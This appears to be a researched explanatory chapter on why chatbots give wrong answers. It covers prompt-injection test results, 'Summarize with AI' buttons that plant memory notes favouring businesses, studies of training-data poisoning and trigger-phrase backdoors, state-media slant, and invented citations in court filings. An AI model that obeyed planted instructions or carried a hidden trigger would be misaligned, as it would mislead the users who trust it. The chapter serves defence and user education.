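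The passenger's chatbot may read a page only once, but an attacker can privately test different versions of a hidden instruction on the same chatbot, then publish one that works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The reported 63% suggests that some attacks kept failing however often Gray Swan repeated them, while others succeeded much more easily.

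A model's resistance also depends on the product around it and the task it is doing. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards, compared with the 0.5% in the table. Another company's app could use the same model without those safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding task. When it operated a computer through the screen, the chance that an attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

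Edelman and colleagues got a much less reassuring result for Claude Opus 5. In one of their tests, it was about as likely to carry out an unwanted task when the request came from outside text posing as the user's (29.7%) as when it came from the user (28.6%). But the researchers let the attacker insert any text, with no filtering, which many real products would not allow. The result shows that the model still has the weakness, though the system card shows that most of the attacks in Anthropic's tests didn't exploit it.

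There is less evidence about Google's newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports some successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon and says no other known test has achieved any. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the claim also implies that Gemini 4 Carbon is hard to attack.

None of these percentages is the passenger's chance of getting a biased answer. Gray Swan's attacks were designed to make models do serious harm, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. A request to mention a particular firm looks much more like something a user might want, and a safeguard that blocks suspicious payments wouldn't stop it. It is reasonable to expect models to resist such requests less well, but these tests don't measure that.

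### Instructions behind a "summarize" button

Companies have already tried to influence recommendations in this way. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt the business has written. The prompt combines a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

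Microsoft's security researchers looked for such requests in links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. Over 60 days they found at least 50 different ones from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Many probably regarded the buttons as ordinary marketing. Free tools for adding them to a website are advertised as a way to get a business into AI assistants' memory.

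The count is good evidence that companies are trying this, but it includes only links that Microsoft saw in email, so the true number could be far higher. It also includes all attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's examples of harm, including a business that loses its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

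The buttons also get around the defence that developers are working hardest on, which is getting models to distinguish the user's messages from web pages. Even a model that did this perfectly would still accept the request, because clicking the button sends it as the user's own message. To prevent this, the app would have to show the user the full request before sending it, or ask before saving anything to memory.

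### How one saved note affects later answers

An instruction on a web page normally stops affecting the assistant when the conversation ends, because the next one starts with a new context, but saved memory carries over. Suppose the passenger clicks a "summarize" button on a claims firm's article about the 2026 reform, and her assistant saves a note that the firm is a reliable source on travel law. A month later she asks whether she can get a refund for a delayed train.

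The assistant checks its saved notes for anything relevant and finds the one about travel law. It adds the note to the context as one of her preferences, and the context may not show that a company wrote it. The note may also influence the web search. If the search query includes the firm's name, the firm's pages will be near the top of the results. The model reads them alongside the note that she trusts the firm, and she gets an answer with a link to a real page that supports it.

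A saved note about whom to trust can therefore affect more answers than a single false fact. If the assistant had saved "the deadline is seven days", the error would affect only questions about that deadline. A note that a firm is reliable can affect answers on any subject the firm has written about, including questions that didn't exist when she clicked the button. Microsoft adds that many of the websites had comment sections or forums. An assistant that has saved a site as trustworthy may also treat what strangers post there as reliable.

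In Microsoft's invented example, a finance director clicks a button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, she chooses a supplier of computing services on an assistant's advice, and by then she has little chance of connecting the advice to the click.

### What a user can do

Most assistants let users view their saved memory and delete entries. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, these are under the personalisation settings, where users can also turn the feature off. An entry is suspect if it praises a company, names a preferred source or gives a standing order that the user doesn't remember giving. Microsoft suggests clearing the whole memory from time to time after clicking doubtful links. That also deletes useful details, but the user can re-enter those in a few minutes.

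It is easier to keep such notes out in the first place. Someone who wants a summary can open the assistant and ask for one in their own words instead of using the button on the page. This avoids the company's request, but not any instruction hidden in the article. People should also read a prompt copied from a website before sending it, especially any part about what the assistant should remember or always do.

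A chatbot's recommendation deserves suspicion if it comes without a reason, especially if the user didn't ask for a recommendation. Microsoft advises asking the assistant to explain the recommendation and give references. The references let the user check whether anyone independent of the recommended company agrees. The explanation is weaker evidence, because the model writes it with the planted note still in its context and can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice.

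A better test is to ask the same question in new chats, with memory on and then with it off. Each setting needs a few tries, because a chatbot's answers vary anyway. If the passenger's assistant recommends the claims firm every time with memory on and never with it off, a saved note is the likely cause.

Files from unknown senders belong in a separate conversation. If the passenger uploads a leaflet that a stranger emailed her and then asks about her court deadline in the same chat, any instruction in the leaflet is still in the context when the model answers. A new chat leaves the leaflet out unless the assistant saved part of it to memory, so she should turn memory off before opening the file.

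Even with these habits, the passenger can't see text that a page's author has hidden from human readers, and she may not know which pages the chatbot read but didn't cite. She also can't tell whether the app's safeguards removed an instruction or missed it. Even if she sees no planted note in her saved memory, an instruction on a page the chatbot has just read can change the answer without leaving anything there.

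## Falsehoods in the training data

Someone who could see everything a chatbot read before answering could, in principle, find a false page or a hidden instruction. A falsehood in the training text is much harder to find because it ends up in the chatbot's weights. If the passenger's chatbot learned from forum posts that airlines owe double the ticket price, nobody can simply look up that claim in the weights and delete it.

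### Why the model can't notice

Good calibration doesn't protect a base model from falsehoods in its training data. If nine in ten training passages about an obscure rule contain the same error, a model that gives the wrong version a 90% probability is well calibrated to the text, even though it is badly wrong about the rule.

A false page in the context may conflict with what the model learned in training, which gives the model two versions to compare. If the model learned the falsehood in training, it has no correct version to compare unless the training text also contained the truth. When it didn't, asking for a confidence figure, repeating the question and starting a new session tend to fail together, because all three rely on the same weights.

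*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, describes models as inherently unable to recognise and disregard poisoned data, and training sets as too large for experts to screen fully. "Inherently" seems too strong for famous myths, since the training text usually includes articles refuting them. It fits obscure subjects better, where the only version in the training text may be false.

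Models can repeat falsehoods that no attacker planted. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, they reproduce health myths from their training text and often add scientific-sounding causal explanations, which can make a myth more convincing than it was in the original post.

### How little false text can be enough

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to make harmful medical errors. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%.

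The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the standard tests for medical models. A test can reveal a planted falsehood only if its questions cover that falsehood. Checking the output against a database of established medical relationships worked better, catching 91.9% of the harmful content. About one in five of the warnings from this check was a false alarm, according to the review's figures.

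*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training text. About 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

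The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. They did not plant a false belief, so this doesn't mean that 250 web pages can teach a chatbot a lie about flight compensation. Little or nothing else in the training text conflicts with what the documents teach about a rare trigger phrase, whereas every accurate page about a well-known rule contradicts a false claim about it. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

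### What a direct question misses

If standard tests miss a planted falsehood, a tester might ask the model about it directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined how much this reveals. They gave eight open models, most with fewer than 10 billion weights, extra training on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin".

They then tested each model in two ways. The direct test compared the probabilities the model gave to the true and false capitals. In the other test, a simple program picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question named four of the cities and asked whether the capital was among them. The program always followed the same rule, so its choice could change only if the model's answers changed.

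For each model trained on false statements, Tian and Rizoiu trained a *matched truthful control*, another copy of the model trained on the same material with true statements in place of the false ones. They needed these controls because extra training can damage a model even when all of it is true. After training on false capitals, one model scored 4.4 points lower on a general knowledge test than it had originally, but only 0.3 points lower than its truthful control, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training itself.

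The table shows four of the eight models after 1,000 added statements per country, as percentages.

| Model | False capital preferred, direct test | False capital picked in game, truthful control | False capital picked in game, false training | Game accuracy, truthful control | Game accuracy, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
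| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

In the direct test, all eight models gave the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, training on falsehoods made the models pick it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. When the researchers trained six of the models on 4,000 statements per country, the increase was 4.5 to 17.2 points.

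Part of this gap comes from the game's design. The program's rule tolerates one wrong answer, so the false capital wins only if several answers favour it. But the effect was also weaker on single questions, where the smallest model favoured the group containing the false capital 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthful models. The falsehood may have appeared so reliably in the direct test because that test closely resembled the training sentences.

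Training on falsehoods also caused errors that didn't involve the false capital. Gemma 2 9B lost 26 points of accuracy but picked the false capital only 10 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may choose a third city. A tester who looked only for "Berlin" would miss these errors.

A model could also pass the direct test even though false training had changed its choices in the games. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the truthful control picked the true capital and the falsely trained model picked the false one. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way in only about three games. The model's preference for the true capital had shrunk from overwhelming to almost nothing, but the direct test still counted these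 cases as passes because it records only which capital the model prefers.

A chatbot could therefore tell the passenger correctly that she is owed €400 and still give her bad advice. If her ticket cost €250 and the airline offered her €450 to settle the claim, a model that had also absorbed the false rule about double the ticket price might advise her to hold out for €500. Tests for a falsehood should include tasks that use the fact, such as writing a summary or making a decision, as well as direct questions about it.

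These experiments exposed models very heavily to false statements, which made up about 35% of the training tokens in some runs. The results are good evidence that direct questions can mislead a tester, but they can't show how often false training text leads ordinary chatbots to give bad advice.

#### A number that faded and a story that stayed

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

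The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The copies trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers responded to requests that hadn't mentioned arson. Only seven gave the false figure of 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the claims.

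In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 58% of answers. Passages with the wrong number and the correct legal wording led to no such claims. A fact-checker who corrects only the number may therefore leave in place the wording that leads to false claims.

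### Whether corrections help

Accurate text in training can improve answers, though the evidence is weak. Training on the corrected bushfire posts led to far fewer false claims about arrests than training on the originals, but neutral text worked at least as well. The benefit may therefore have come only from leaving out the false posts.

Another task gives better evidence that corrections help. The researchers asked the models how many people police had charged, then checked whether each answer fell on the right side of 50 and of 100. The results were wrong in 86 of 96 cases after training on the false posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after the corrected posts. But none of the models gave the right number at the end of training.

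Corrections may also come too late. In one experiment, a small Qwen model learned false capitals in place of the true ones and was then trained further on the true ones. It passed 96% to 100% of the direct tests afterwards, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Truthful controls given the same further training scored 88.4%. In another experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected model scored 82.7%. The two experiments differed in other ways and used only three runs each, but the result fits the idea that a model recovers better if it learned the truth alongside the falsehoods.

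Giving the model the facts with the question worked better. When the request explained how the police's legal categories differ, none of 12 answers from models trained on the false posts said people had been arrested for arson, though three still gave the wrong number of charges. The passenger can do something similar by pasting the official rules into the chat with her question.

### State media and the language of the question

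A government that controls its country's news also shapes the text that models train on, whether or not it intends to. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence through six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers searched a public training collection for passages that closely matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched. They made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language part and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

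The researchers gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, further training on government-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after the full training it answered that China is a democracy. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had weaker effects, which suggests that the scripted articles' effect was not just due to their being in Chinese. But recently added text tends to have an outsized influence, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the same articles in ordinary training.

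Commercial models showed the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% on other subjects. Among 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, the less free a country's press was, the more models favoured its government in the local language.

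Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings from GPT-3.5 held when the researchers repeated the work on newer models, including GPT-5.5. The researchers have no evidence that governments had been trying to influence chatbots this way. The link across countries is only a correlation, and companies don't reveal their training text.

A favourable answer may contain only true statements but leave out the criticism. NewsGuard's audit in Mandarin and English showed that false claims can also vary with language. Someone who reads two languages can ask a political question in both and treat a difference between the answers as a reason to look further.

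Developers can also slant answers deliberately. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines models whose developers must restrict sensitive content under Chinese regulations. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than three Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese. DeepSeek's written reasoning often mentioned avoiding sensitive topics, which suggests that its developer set rules about them. But it also rated some Western leaders highly, probably because of the Western text in its training data.

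### Poisoning compared with ordinary error

Deliberate poisoning is probably a much smaller risk to the passenger than an ordinary mistake. Even without an attack, the most accurate model gets about 13% of its definite answers to specialist questions wrong. None of the poisoning experiments found a chatbot in public use that had learned a false belief from an attack. This is only modestly reassuring, because poisoned models can pass standard tests.

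An attacker also faces obstacles. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into a training set. The chance is low because only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, and text that does get onto a page has only about a 4% chance of ending up in the training set. Getting 250 copies in by trying pages at random would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. The estimate relies on one openly published filtering process, and the leading companies may filter their text differently.

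Post-training weakened the effect as well. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that promoted one company over a competitor. Their largest model preferred the promoted company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. But they measured preference by comparing the probabilities of two answers, and this kind of test can miss effects on later decisions.

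Someone who wants to mislead the passenger can also do it more easily by putting a false page online for chatbots to find through search. The BBC journalist's invented hot-dog ranking reached several chatbots this way within 24 hours, while text planted for training must get through filtering and has no effect until a new model is trained on it. Poisoning the training data makes more sense for an attacker who wants to influence answers given without a search, or who wants a falsehood to last after the pages containing it are gone. It is most likely to work on obscure subjects and in languages with little text online, where there are the fewest accurate pages to counter it.

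## Why people accept wrong answers and what it has cost them

A falsehood harms the passenger only if she accepts it and acts on it, whether it came from a guess, a web page or the training data. Experiments suggest that she often would, partly because she can tell little about an answer's accuracy from its text.

### What readers can tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers, calculated from token probabilities, with the confidence of people who had read only the model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

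In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' normal explanations. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Answers that were right | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
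| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the models' answers were right, although the models' own probabilities were much more informative. On the multiple-choice questions, readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were less accurate than usual.

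A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied how confident the explanations sounded and how long they were. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was a bare answer of about nine words, a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of 64 to 115.

Readers were less confident in answers that expressed doubt, so people do respond to hedging. But they were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in bare answers. The extra length didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a difference that could be due to chance. A user who asks for a fuller explanation to help her judge an answer may end up more convinced but no better at judging it.

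The hedges in this experiment didn't depend on the models' internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them didn't know enough about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. Honest hedging is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up.

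The models are old, and current chatbots that link to their sources give readers more information for judging an answer. The effect of length may well persist, though, because it depends more on the readers than on the model.

### When "I don't know" disappears

People can abstain from answering, as models can. A passenger who doesn't know her court deadline is safer admitting it than acting on a guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still abstain when an AI answer is available.

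The researchers ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Everyone was asked the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, to rule out the explanation that people used it heavily because it gave good advice.

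In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results per 100 questions from one of these three, which had 843 participants. Those playing for money in that experiment saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The "wrong" column is 100 minus the other two.

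| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI available, no money | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, money | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI available, money | 8 | 16 | 76 |

The number of right answers fell from 28 to 11 when people used the AI, which would not have happened if they had used it only to fill gaps in their knowledge. Some participants must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people who were not playing for money rated theirs at 30 out of 100 on average without AI and 76 with it, even though the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

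Having money at stake made people more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But they still answered far too often, even though they could decline a question without losing anything. With AI, they got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong. At 10 cents gained or lost per answer, that was an average loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent without AI.

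Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would do less to get people to say "I don't know" again when AI was available, but none of the three experiments showed this. In the one shown above, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people with AI can still use their own judgment but are less willing to.

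In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the questions when they saw no AI answer and 1% when they saw one. The passenger may therefore be affected even if she only searched for the regulation and never asked a chatbot.

It isn't clear why people accept wrong answers from AI. People usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, and they tend to become less sure when it conflicts with their own view. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people moved most of the way towards the AI's advice and became surer. They may trust AI more than a stranger, or a ready answer may make declining seem like a wasted opportunity. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that fluent text may cut short the doubt that would otherwise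 make someone pause. Their experiments can't separate these explanations.

The results also don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Participants had no way of knowing that this AI was so poor at these questions, and someone who had found other chatbots reliable had a fair reason to believe its answers. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

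### When accepting the answer is sensible

Without AI or money, people in the film experiment got 28 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. If they had copied every answer from a better chatbot, they would have got more right answers as long as it was right more than 28% of the time. They would also have got fewer wrong answers if it was right more than 60% of the time. If its accuracy was between those two figures, they would have got more right answers but also more wrong ones.

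Leading models are well above both thresholds on many subjects. Claude Fable 5.2 is above them even on the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience. Most people could answer few of those questions from memory.

Steyvers and colleagues' results also suggest that AI helped. Their participants got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right with GPT-3.5's help and 45% with PaLM2's, while people without specialist knowledge scored about 35% on similar questions in an earlier study that the paper cites. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people were different. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and overriding it didn't help. When they chose another answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

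A high rate of agreement with a chatbot isn't by itself evidence of overreliance. A person who trusts chatbots less will reject more of their right answers as well as their wrong ones, and may end up worse off. A way of telling right answers from wrong ones would help, but the participants in these experiments mostly lacked one.

### Fewer errors, but less checking

Better models can make this problem harder, because people have less reason to check a chatbot that is usually right. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an older chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and a wary user misses 40% of those errors, so she accepts 8 wrong answers. If a newer chatbot gets only 10 wrong, but she trusts it more and misses 90% of the errors, she accepts 9.

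| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of errors missed | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chatbot | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Newer chatbot | 10 | 90% | 9 |

A user who checks less can cancel out a moderate improvement in a chatbot's accuracy, but not a very large one. The number of errors she accepts is the number the chatbot makes multiplied by the share she misses. If the error rate halves, she is worse off only if the share she misses more than doubles. If the chatbot's errors fall to 5 in 100 answers, she can't accept more than 5 even if she never checks anything.

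The count gives every error the same weight, though some do more harm than others. Someone who has come to trust a chatbot with film trivia may start using it for tax returns, where one accepted error could cost more than all the earlier ones. But they also save the time they used to spend checking.

Neither set of experiments followed the same people while their chatbot improved, so the 90% figure is only a possibility. Court records give some idea of what happens when people stop checking altogether.

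### Invented citations in court

Courts have the best public record of errors that people accepted from chatbots. A lawyer who relies on an earlier decision has to cite it, and the other side has a reason to look it up. If the decision doesn't exist, the judge may write about that. Most users have no opponent reading their chatbot's answers, so an error about a medicine or a pension is much less likely to enter the public record.

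*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. In 2023 a New York judge found that the claimant's lawyers had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

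Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The number of cases per quarter has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He also thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests and that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

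The fall is encouraging, but the latest figures will probably rise as more decisions are found. Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can search for the name and find nothing. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot, because someone has to read it. The HalluHard test found that models with web search now seldom invent a reference but still often misreport what a real source says.

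#### What the count includes

The database includes many people who represented themselves and many lawyers who received no professional sanction. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed it on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases carried a professional sanction. A further count found a sum of money in 158 of the lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000, though some of these sums were the other side's legal fees, not fines.

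Courts named the AI tool in only 117 of the database's 587 cases involving lawyers. About half of those 117 involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold specifically to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead only because more people use it.

These counts can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people have prepared with AI. The 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 such documents, but only 0.2% of a million. The true share with invented material could be higher than either figure, since the database leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar British list, says its 101 entries may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower courts never publish their decisions. His list includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones.

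#### Witnesses who didn't exist

In September 2026 the Supreme Court of New Mexico held a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt over an appeal against a murder conviction. His client, Oscar Renee Sandoval, was serving a life sentence. Aarons told the court that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

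The brief Aarons filed contained testimony from four people who didn't exist, including a police officer with a full name. It also attributed false testimony to three other people, including false descriptions of the gunman's clothes, and misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which quotes the court's order, reports that Aarons admitted he had checked neither the facts nor the law before signing.

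The court fined Aarons $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It said he lacked remorse and concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful, that he had made an honest mistake, and that he hadn't understood how much AI could make up.

Unlike the New York lawyers in *Mata*, who had asked ChatGPT to find decisions, Aarons had supplied the record and wanted a summary. People may reasonably expect a chatbot to be safer when they give it the source, and on the whole it probably is. But Aarons could have caught the invented witnesses by searching the transcript for their names.

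### Proven harm and errors caught in time

The court caught the false testimony while Sandoval's appeal was still pending, and a public defender took over the case. The proven consequences are the fine, the contempt finding and the time the court and the new lawyer had to spend. Any harm to Sandoval himself was still uncertain in September, because the court hadn't decided his appeal.

Britain's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, put invented cases before the High Court in an extradition matter. The errors emerged before the hearing, and the judge said they had no effect on the argument or on his judgment, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*.

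The extradition errors don't seem to have been isolated. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited another imaginary case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post that quotes the report. In the last film experiment, too, an AI answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

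The harm is clearest in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The claimants' lawyers filed three documents over five months with 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The federal court dismissed the lawsuit, so the clients lost their chance of winning it. The court also fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and awarded $94,704 in costs and fees. *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a local lawyer who had taken little part in the case has to pay 15% of that award, or about $14,200.

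These penalties are not typical for a chatbot's error. The judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", the ABA Journal reports. The court also imposed part of the penalty for what it called a cover-up, because the lawyers had later deleted the fake cases but left in the legal claims those cases were supposed to support.

People who represent themselves can lose their cases too. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a complaint against the Federal National Mortgage Association and ordered the plaintiff to pay legal costs, after finding two invented cases and a misrepresented document. In an Australian appeal the same year, the court found that the authorities a man cited didn't exist and dismissed his appeal. It also found no merit in his other arguments, so he would probably have lost even without the chatbot's errors.

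Some lawyers lose their credibility over invented citations but still win because they were right about the law, Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In one case the article describes, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, then granted part of what he had asked for.

Even errors that don't change the result do harm. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, pointed out that they waste the other side's and the court's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote. The other side's lawyers have to search for each made-up case before they can say it doesn't exist, and they may bill their client by the hour for that work.

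### Who has to answer for a wrong answer

In these cases, courts held the person who filed the document responsible, whichever tool produced the error. In *Farris*, a 2026 case in a US federal appeals court, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a legal AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw. The court said that the risk of error remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. The CPS took the same view of its own mistake, telling the High Court that AI may have been the immediate source but that the "operative cause was human error in the failure to verify".

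A prompt and honest admission can reduce the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a third court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the errors.

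In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled that Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words, which makes the company liable for false claims in them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

The court refused to treat the summaries like ordinary search results, which mainly point to what other people have written. Doing so would have given Google a better chance of avoiding liability. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Stanciuc notes that the ruling could affect every company that offers AI answers if it stands. But it comes from one court in one country, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False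 Claims* (2026) notes that there are still few rulings on such questions anywhere.

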